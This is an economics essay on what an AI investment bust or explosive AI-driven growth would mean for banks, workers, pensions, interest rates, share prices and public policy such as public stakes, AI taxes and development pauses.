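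Banks outside Britain look less secure. The IMF's October stress test combined an AI slowdown with trouble in bond markets. Banks overall stayed resilient, but Vamvakidis and Wu report that banks with 22% of the world's banking assets ended up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. Those banks are also forming closer links with investment funds and other non-bank lenders. Many private lending funds have promised credit on demand. In a crisis, their borrowers could all ask for it at once, leaving the funds short of cash and forcing them to refuse new customers.

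A bust in late 2026 would therefore probably resemble 2001 more than 2008, when banks had borrowed heavily to hold mortgages that went bad. Shareholders would bear most of the loss, and most banks would survive. The comparison becomes less reassuring as AI companies rely more on borrowed money and less on their own cash. Monica de Bolle, a former IMF economist, told SAN that debt made the boom look fragile and created a risk of recession and job losses.

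### Jobs, pensions and public finances

Construction workers would probably be among the first to lose their jobs. British railway companies employed roughly 250,000 people on construction in 1847 but only about 60,000 in 1850. Building a data centre takes far more people than running one, so many of the construction jobs are temporary even without a bust. In a bust, these jobs would end at the same time, and workers would have more trouble finding other projects.

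Technology workers could suffer too. In 2002 Michael Powell, then head of America's telecom regulator, told the Senate that the telecom bust had eliminated about 500,000 jobs. AI start-ups employ far fewer people for each dollar they spend, so most of the job losses might come at larger companies trying to save money, though this is conjecture.

A bust would not necessarily protect other workers from automation either. The IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, expects AI to improve, downgrade or eliminate around 40% of jobs over time, according to The Korea Times. If AI kept improving while its suppliers went bankrupt, employers could pay less to use it and might be under more pressure to cut staff.

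Pension savers' losses would depend on their age and what else they owned. If American shares fell by 45%, someone with $200,000 in an S&P 500 fund would have $110,000 left and would need a gain of 82% to recover. At 7% a year, that would take almost nine years. Someone with 60% in that fund and 40% in bonds that held their value would lose 27%. A young saver could benefit by buying shares at the lower prices, but a person about to retire might have to sell.

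Governments and central banks have less room to help than they had in 2001. The US Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% that year, and the federal government had run a budget surplus the year before. In 2026 energy prices have pushed up inflation, and 14 of 33 major central banks have raised rates since the second quarter, according to Realtid. An AI bust would reduce demand and should eventually lower inflation, but a central bank might wait for that before cutting rates. The Bank of England thinks AI's demand for capital may be raising interest rates worldwide, so cancelling data centres could make borrowing slightly cheaper for everyone else.

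Slower growth makes government debt harder to sustain. Suppose a government owes 100% of GDP and borrows only to pay the 4% interest on it. If GDP grows by 5% a year in cash terms, the debt falls to 99% of GDP after a year. If GDP grows by only 3%, the debt rises to 101%. The government would also collect less tax and pay more unemployment benefit, so the actual increase would be larger. Investors who had counted on AI to speed up growth might then demand higher interest, which would add to the debt.

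### Research after an AI winter

AI research has lost its funding before, in periods called AI winters. In 1966 a committee advising the American government found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and nearly all American funding for machine translation stopped. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical survey of AI for Britain's Science Research Council. Most British universities then lost their government support for AI.

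Another AI winter began in the late 1980s. Companies had been selling expensive computers designed to run the programming language LISP, until cheaper general-purpose machines matched their performance. The market for LISP machines collapsed in 1987, and government agencies also cut their AI programmes.

These cuts delayed some useful ideas along with the ones that had failed. Research on neural networks continued with little money. In 2004 a Canadian research institute began to fund a small programme led by Geoffrey Hinton, whose group helped to start the deep-learning boom eight years later. Nobody can tell how much sooner the boom might have started with steadier funding, because the researchers also needed faster chips and more data.

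Earlier AI winters are a limited guide to a future one. Governments then paid for most AI research, so a few officials could stop much of it. Today large companies pay for much of it from their profits, and their customers already use the results. Alphabet would probably continue its research after a bust, but independent developers that depend on new investment might have to stop training large models.

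University researchers might gain for a while. If the rent on idle chips fell by 80%, an experiment that once cost $5 million would cost $1 million. Researchers could afford to test unusual ideas, including some that developers neglected while scaling up transformers. But universities would still need money for salaries, and governments with rising debts might not provide it.

### Safeguards and what they cost

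In October the IMF called for curbs on margin loans and derivatives where their use is "excessive", according to The Business Times. Such limits would reduce forced selling like July's, but they would also reduce investors' gains in good years and leave fewer buyers with money to spend when prices fall.

Regulators could also make banks hold more capital against loans to AI companies, or cap how much they lend to the sector. Vamvakidis and Wu recommend both. Suppose a bank has to fund 10% of a $1 billion data-centre loan with shareholders' money, on which it needs to earn 12%, and can borrow the rest at 5%. Funding the loan costs the bank 5.7% a year. If regulators raised the requirement to 20%, the bank could lose $200 million, rather than $100 million, before its depositors or lenders lost anything. But funding the loan would then cost 6.4% a year, an extra $7 million, which the bank would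 try to pass on to the borrower.

A rule that covered only banks might move the lending to private funds, which regulators know less about. The IMF therefore wants limits on those funds too. The Bank of England has begun to test how they would behave in a crisis. Its *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* assumes that British output falls by 4%, shares fall by 35% and the Bank's interest rate rises to 7%. The exercise could reveal hidden links between lenders at little cost, but it does not limit what they lend. Its crisis also begins with disrupted supply chains and high inflation, so it only partly tests how the funds would behave in an AI bust.

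Britain is loosening some of its bank rules. In December 2025 the Bank of England announced the first cut since 2008 in the capital banks need, to encourage lending. In July 2026 it proposed lowering another requirement for large domestic banks by about 0.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). A bank with £100 billion of assets could then hold about £200 million less capital. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, report that the Bank went ahead with plans to ease requirements for domestic lenders in November, on the same day it warned of growing risks.

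The decision is easier to defend than its timing makes it seem, because these banks lend mainly to British households and businesses, and the Bank also wants more of their capital to be available to absorb losses in a crisis. But a bank with less capital has less protection if an AI bust causes a wider recession and its ordinary borrowers cannot repay their loans.

Governments could prepare by reducing their debts, as the IMF urges, but higher taxes or lower spending would hurt people now to protect them from a crash that might never come. Josh Lipsky of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, says that France, Germany and the United States are moving in the opposite direction.

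Limits on borrowing also carry a risk if regulators impose them late in a boom. A fund with $100 of capital and leverage of four holds $400 of shares. If a new rule allowed leverage of only three, the fund would have to sell $100 of shares, and many funds selling together could start the crash the rule was meant to prevent. Regulators could apply the limit only to new loans, but existing loans would remain dangerous until borrowers repaid them.

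## What happens to investors and society if growth is explosive

Many people own AI shares because they expect AI to transform the economy and make shareholders rich. Rapid progress alone would not make them rich. The companies they own would also have to keep the profits, those profits would have to hold their value when interest rates changed, and governments would have to leave the profits to shareholders. The same success could make people who live on wages worse off.

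### Who would collect the profits

If several companies sell similar AI, price competition passes most of the gain to their customers. An explosion might instead let one developer pull far ahead, but investors would need to own part of that developer to share in the gain. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, point out that it may not be on the stock market. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, but a private company, or one not yet founded, could overtake it.

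Chip owners have the same problem, but it develops more slowly. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) expect compute to earn very high returns while it is scarce. Once companies have built enough, compute may earn no more than other capital, though this could take a long time.

Governments might also take some of the profits. Chow and colleagues think a government could nationalise a company that developed transformative AI. The American government already influences what AI developers sell. In July 2026 it partly lifted an export ban on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and let OpenAI release GPT-5.6 after a delay of several weeks, according to Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*.

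The risk of a government takeover matters most in the outcomes investors are counting on. Suppose a company has an 80% chance of being worth $1 trillion and a 20% chance of explosive growth that makes it worth $20 trillion. Its expected value is $4.8 trillion, $4 trillion of which comes from the explosive case. If the government would take half of the company in that case, the expected value falls to $2.8 trillion.

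### Why faster growth can lower share prices

Faster growth can also push up the interest rate that investors use to value future profits. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. Economists describe this with the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate = impatience + growth / flexibility

Explosive growth would raise the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. How high it would go depends partly on impatience, which is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and flexibility, which is how readily they move spending between years when interest rates change (economists call it the elasticity of intertemporal substitution). With impatience of 1% a year and flexibility of 1, growth of 1% gives a rate of 2%, while growth of 30%, which Chow and colleagues define as an AI growth explosion,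 would give 31%. A risk of human extinction also raises the rate, because people who may not survive have less reason to save.

The table shows what a company's profit in ten years is worth today if it earns $100 now and its profits grow as fast as the economy.

| Flexibility | Value with 2% growth | Value with 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $74 | $5 |
| 1 | $90 | $90 |
| 2 | $100 | $406 |

At a flexibility of 1, higher interest rates cancel out the effect of higher profits on share prices. A company whose profits grow about 20-fold in ten years, in line with the economy, is worth no more than before. Its shareholders gain only if it captures a larger share of the economy, as a successful AI company might. At a flexibility below 1, faster growth lowers share prices. Economists disagree about the true figure, and one estimate based on mortgages is only 0.1. According to an essay by Chow,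 Halperin and Mazlish on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Stanford economist John Cochrane thinks faster growth lowers share prices in practice.

The link between growth and interest rates has some support in ordinary times. Across many countries, Chow and colleagues found that when forecasters raised their growth expectations by one percentage point, real interest rates typically rose by about half a point. But growth explained little of the variation in rates, and no country in the data was growing at close to 30%. Faster growth can also fail to raise rates if it is very uncertain, because people then save as a precaution, or if new products keep extra spending as valuable to people as before.

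Bond markets have so far moved in the other direction. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied American government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The clearest falls came around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner.

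If the gains from AI go to shareholders, everyone else may expect to become poorer and buy safe bonds, which could lower interest rates even if growth is explosive. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Low rates would not necessarily help share prices, because in the same model the extra return that investors require for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

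*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), an earlier paper, finds nearly the opposite. In its model, wealthier households will control more of the AI that replaces workers, so people compete to build up wealth beforehand, and interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%. Because the models disagree, bond yields are a poor guide to whether investors expect explosive growth.

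Wachter and Wachter estimate smaller effects. They infer long-run growth of about 7% a year from AI companies' investment and industry forecasts. In their estimate, this raises the safe interest rate by about half a percentage point and the extra return on shares by about three. If investors who required a 10% return and expected profits to grow by 4% a year instead required 13.5% and expected 7%, the earlier formula implies that they would pay 15.4 times a company's yearly profit, down from 16.7. Share prices would then be slightly lower relative to current profits, despite much faster growth.

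### AI shares as insurance

Someone who expects to lose from AI may have a good reason to buy AI shares even at a high price. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a household that buys AI shares as insurance against losing its income. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, wrote the specification and had AI agents produce most of the paper.

In the model, there is a small chance each year that AI suddenly raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). AI companies' share of all dividends also jumps from 15% to 32%, so their dividends rise 3.2-fold. Because AI shares pay most when the household most needs money, they are worth more in advance. If the yearly chance is 1%, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividends and other shares 13.3 times. At 0.1%, the two ratios are almost equal.

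The result depends on households being unable to buy the stakes that founders and early investors hold, or shares in companies that do not exist yet. If households could buy both, they could insure themselves fully and the high price would mostly disappear. The model also assumes that listed AI companies would capture much of the gain.

Workers would need large savings to insure their pay with AI shares. At a price of 26.5 times dividends, $100,000 of AI shares pays about $3,800 a year, which would rise to about $12,100 after the jump. A worker whose pay fell by $15,000 would need roughly $181,000 of shares for the increase in dividends to cover the loss. Before the jump, each dollar in AI shares would pay half the dividends of a dollar in other shares.

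Chen and Maresca disagree about the return investors require, presumably because they make different assumptions about who buys shares in AI companies. In Chen's model, the buyers would lose from AI, so the shares reduce their risk. If most buyers would gain from AI anyway, the shares add to their risk, so they will pay less.

If people lost control of AI and it killed everyone, shares and bonds would both become worthless, so no share could insure anyone against that outcome. Chow and colleagues note that this risk therefore cannot explain why shares pay more than bonds. High prices for AI shares are also weak evidence that investors consider AI safe, because investors who feared extinction would gain nothing by owning something else. Averaging returns over only the futures in which investors survive can make a reckless bet look attractive.

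### Wages when machines can do the work

Korinek and Suh divide all work into small tasks, ordered by how much compute a machine needs to do them. As technology improves, machines can do more complex tasks. Wages depend on whether automation or investment in new machines moves faster. Suppose a warehouse needs a person to approve every order that its robots pack. More robots mean more orders to approve, so the approver becomes more valuable, until a machine can approve orders too. After that, the approver can earn no more than the machine costs.

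| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

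Korinek and Suh's figures imply that, if some tasks always remain for people, faster automation raises long-run wage growth until machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Beyond that pace, wages grow more slowly, and above 18% they collapse because investment cannot keep up. The exact thresholds depend on assumptions about saving and productivity. Scarce land or minerals would worsen the outlook by limiting how many machines the economy can add. Society could keep wages higher by reserving some jobs for people, such as judge and priest.

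*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, gives more detailed figures for the United States in 2030. It attaches no probabilities to its three scenarios. "Cognitive workers" are people in management, professional, sales and office jobs.

| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of output | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
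| Workers' share of income, 60% without AI | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Total pay, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Income from capital, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |

In the extreme scenario, nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital. But they also own 56% more capital, and somebody has to pay for much of it. Each existing unit of capital earns only about 16% more (1.814/1.563 = 1.16), so someone who already owned a broad mix of assets would gain far less than the 81% rise in total capital income. Owners of a dominant AI company could do much better, but the model doesn't cover that case because it has only one kind of capital and no monopolies.

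Wages for cognitive workers also end up 11.5% lower than without AI, while wages in jobs such as construction and electrical work are 34% higher. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could reverse the gain in those jobs. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ranges from 9% below its level without AI to 30% above, depending on how easily the economy can add capital.

### Employees' share of American income in 2026

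Workers' share of American income had already fallen to 52.8% by the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts the share at 66.2% in late 1960 and 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026.

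A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6% in the third quarter. According to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the first year since 1929 with a share below half. The two measures cover different parts of the economy, so the gap between 52.8% and 49.6% is not a three-point fall in one quarter.

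The bureau also revises its quarterly figures after publishing them. In May it put the first-quarter share at 54.1%, according to Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity*, and later lowered it to 53.7%. That revision is nearly half the size of the fall reported for the second quarter.

AI cannot explain most of the long decline, because the share was already mostly between 54% and 57% in the years after 2010. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the decline mainly to weaker unions and factories moving overseas, and mentions AI only as a possible recent cause. CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy* also cites changes in tax law.

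AI could lower workers' share of income without replacing anyone. If the economy produces $100 of income and workers get $53, an extra $2 of profit for chipmakers reduces the workers' share to 52% (53/102), although their pay has not changed. The record low is therefore consistent with early automation but is weak evidence of it. The share has fallen by about 13 percentage points since 1960, while the extreme scenario for 2030 implies a fall of 15 points in about four years.

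### How success could cause a credit crisis

A worker's largest asset is often future pay. Twenty more years of an $80,000 salary are worth about $1 million today at a 5% interest rate. If AI halved that salary, the worker would lose about $500,000 of that value, while someone with $1 million of AI shares might get richer. If AI disappointed, the shareholder would lose money, but the worker would probably keep the salary unless a recession ended the job. AI shares can therefore make an office worker's finances safer by offsetting some of the lost pay, but they can make an AI engineer's riskier because the engineer's pay already depends on the boom. Even without shares, an electrician might gain from AI at first.

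Workers who lose their pay still owe their debts. Suppose a bank has given 1,000 cognitive workers mortgages of $400,000 each, and unemployment among them rises by 15 percentage points, as in the extreme scenario. If half of the 150 newly unemployed stop paying, and each of their houses sells for $100,000 less than the loan, the bank loses $7.5 million. If shareholders' money funds 10% of the bank's loans, that loss is 1.9% of the loans but almost a fifth of the bank's capital.

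The losses would grow if house prices fell. If explosive growth pushed up interest rates, buyers could borrow less just as some owners had to sell. A monthly payment of about $2,400 covers a 30-year loan of $400,000 at 6% interest, but only about $233,000 at 12%. But Chow and colleagues note that land could become extremely valuable if AI can replace workers but not land.

Lenders to software companies could also lose money. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) reports that early in 2026 investors feared that AI worked too well. If AI replaced the software companies' products, some of the companies might be unable to repay their loans.

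An essay by Citrini, an investment research firm, made fears of this kind widely known in early 2026. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) calls the essay "famous but flawed". Total pay hardly changes even in the extreme scenario, because other workers earn more, which is one reason to doubt a general collapse. Governments would also have a larger economy to tax. But Korinek and colleagues leave out financial disruption and the effect of lower spending by the unemployed, so their model cannot rule out a crisis. The danger would be greatest if jobs disappeared faster than banks could build up capital or governments could organise help.

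### Power and public ownership

If a few companies' AI did much of a country's work, those companies could gain political as well as economic power. Governments would depend on them for tax revenue and defence, and workers would lose much of their bargaining power from being able to strike. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that society should govern AI as a commons, a shared resource, instead of leaving it to companies that compete for profit. Competition from open-weight models would limit the companies' power, but explosive progress could widen the leaders' advantage.

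Public ownership stakes would give everyone a claim on AI profits. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would make major AI companies hand over 50% of their stock to a public wealth fund, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Trump administration officials had reportedly discussed buying stakes, and Sam Altman had suggested that OpenAI could give the government shares voluntarily. By July, OpenAI had reportedly proposed that it and other leading developers each hand over 5%.

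At the valuations given earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic are together worth about $2.85 trillion. A 5% stake in both would be worth about $420 for each American, and a 50% stake about $4,200. These are one-off sums, too small to replace wages, but they would grow if the companies became much more valuable. A public stake is therefore a reasonable hedge, though like private shares, it would pay little if competition passed the profits to customers.

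A government that owned AI companies would also lose money whenever it delayed an unsafe model, which could weaken its judgement as a regulator. Taking half the stock would hurt pension savers who own it and might discourage investment. A voluntary transfer of 5% would do much less harm, though the companies might expect favours in return.

### Taxes and wider share ownership

Taxes could raise money without making the government a shareholder. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for a tax on data centres, Representative Greg Casar for a tax on tokens, and Senator Ron Wyden for a levy on technology companies to help workers who lose their jobs. A token tax would still raise money if price competition wiped out AI profits, but it would make useful AI more expensive. A data-centre tax is easy to collect but could push construction abroad. A tax on profits interferes less with the use of AI,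 but raises little if companies earn little or move their profits elsewhere. O'Neill and colleagues favour a wealth tax and a basic income paid to everyone.

Very fast growth would make redistribution easier to afford. In Chen's most extreme example, the economy becomes ten times as large but the household's consumption halves. A 30% tax on AI owners would raise the household's consumption to 3.5 times its original level, even if more than a quarter of the money were wasted.

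Korinek and colleagues calculate that protecting cognitive workers' total income in their extreme scenario would cost about 9% of GDP a year, roughly what America spends on Social Security and Medicare. But if AI replaced many workers while raising productivity only modestly, and capital was slow to expand, compensation could use up 84% of the economic gain. Even if there were enough money, AI owners might not agree to pay, especially if their political power had grown.

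Governments could instead give people shares. Owners would then receive dividends that didn't depend on each year's budget, and holding the shares through a broad fund would spread the risk of choosing the wrong company. But a fund can't include companies that don't exist yet, and people who urgently need money might sell their shares early. Encouraging people to buy shares would do little for those without savings, and could leave buyers with losses if AI fell short of expectations.

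### A slower pace

Slower automation would give workers time to change jobs and the economy time to build more machines for them to work with. Korinek and Suh find that it could bring workers large gains in their AGI scenarios, but the economy would give up a growing share of its output. The case for slowing down would be weaker if the government could reliably redistribute income, because it might then do better to let output grow and compensate workers.

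Safety is a separate reason to slow down. In June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development of the most advanced AI. Transformer reported in July that the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* goes further, calling on the United States and China to pause training the most advanced models until researchers know much more about keeping them safe. Many readers praised its detail, while others called it unrealistic or undesirable. If only one country paused, the other might take the lead, so each would need a way to check that the other was complying. A pause would also delay any medical or scientific benefits.

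Representative Frank Pallone has proposed a moratorium on building data centres, mainly to slow rising prices. This would be easier to enforce than limits on training, because data centres are hard to hide, but it would also restrict ordinary uses of AI. It could enrich companies that already own data centres by keeping new competitors out. If training were paused instead, developers could still sell their existing models, and today's chips might keep their value for longer, but companies that had leased capacity for future training would have to pay for it anyway.

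Better insurance might also reduce the demand for a slowdown. In one of Chen's examples, very cautious households would give up 1% of their consumption forever to stop AI, even though they would gain from 70% of the transformations that people survived. If they could buy a share of all AI profits, they would let development continue. Chen warns that the general proof behind this example holds only if there is no risk of extinction. Shares or guaranteed payments might therefore win over people who fear for their incomes, but they would not win over those who mainly fear losing control of AI.
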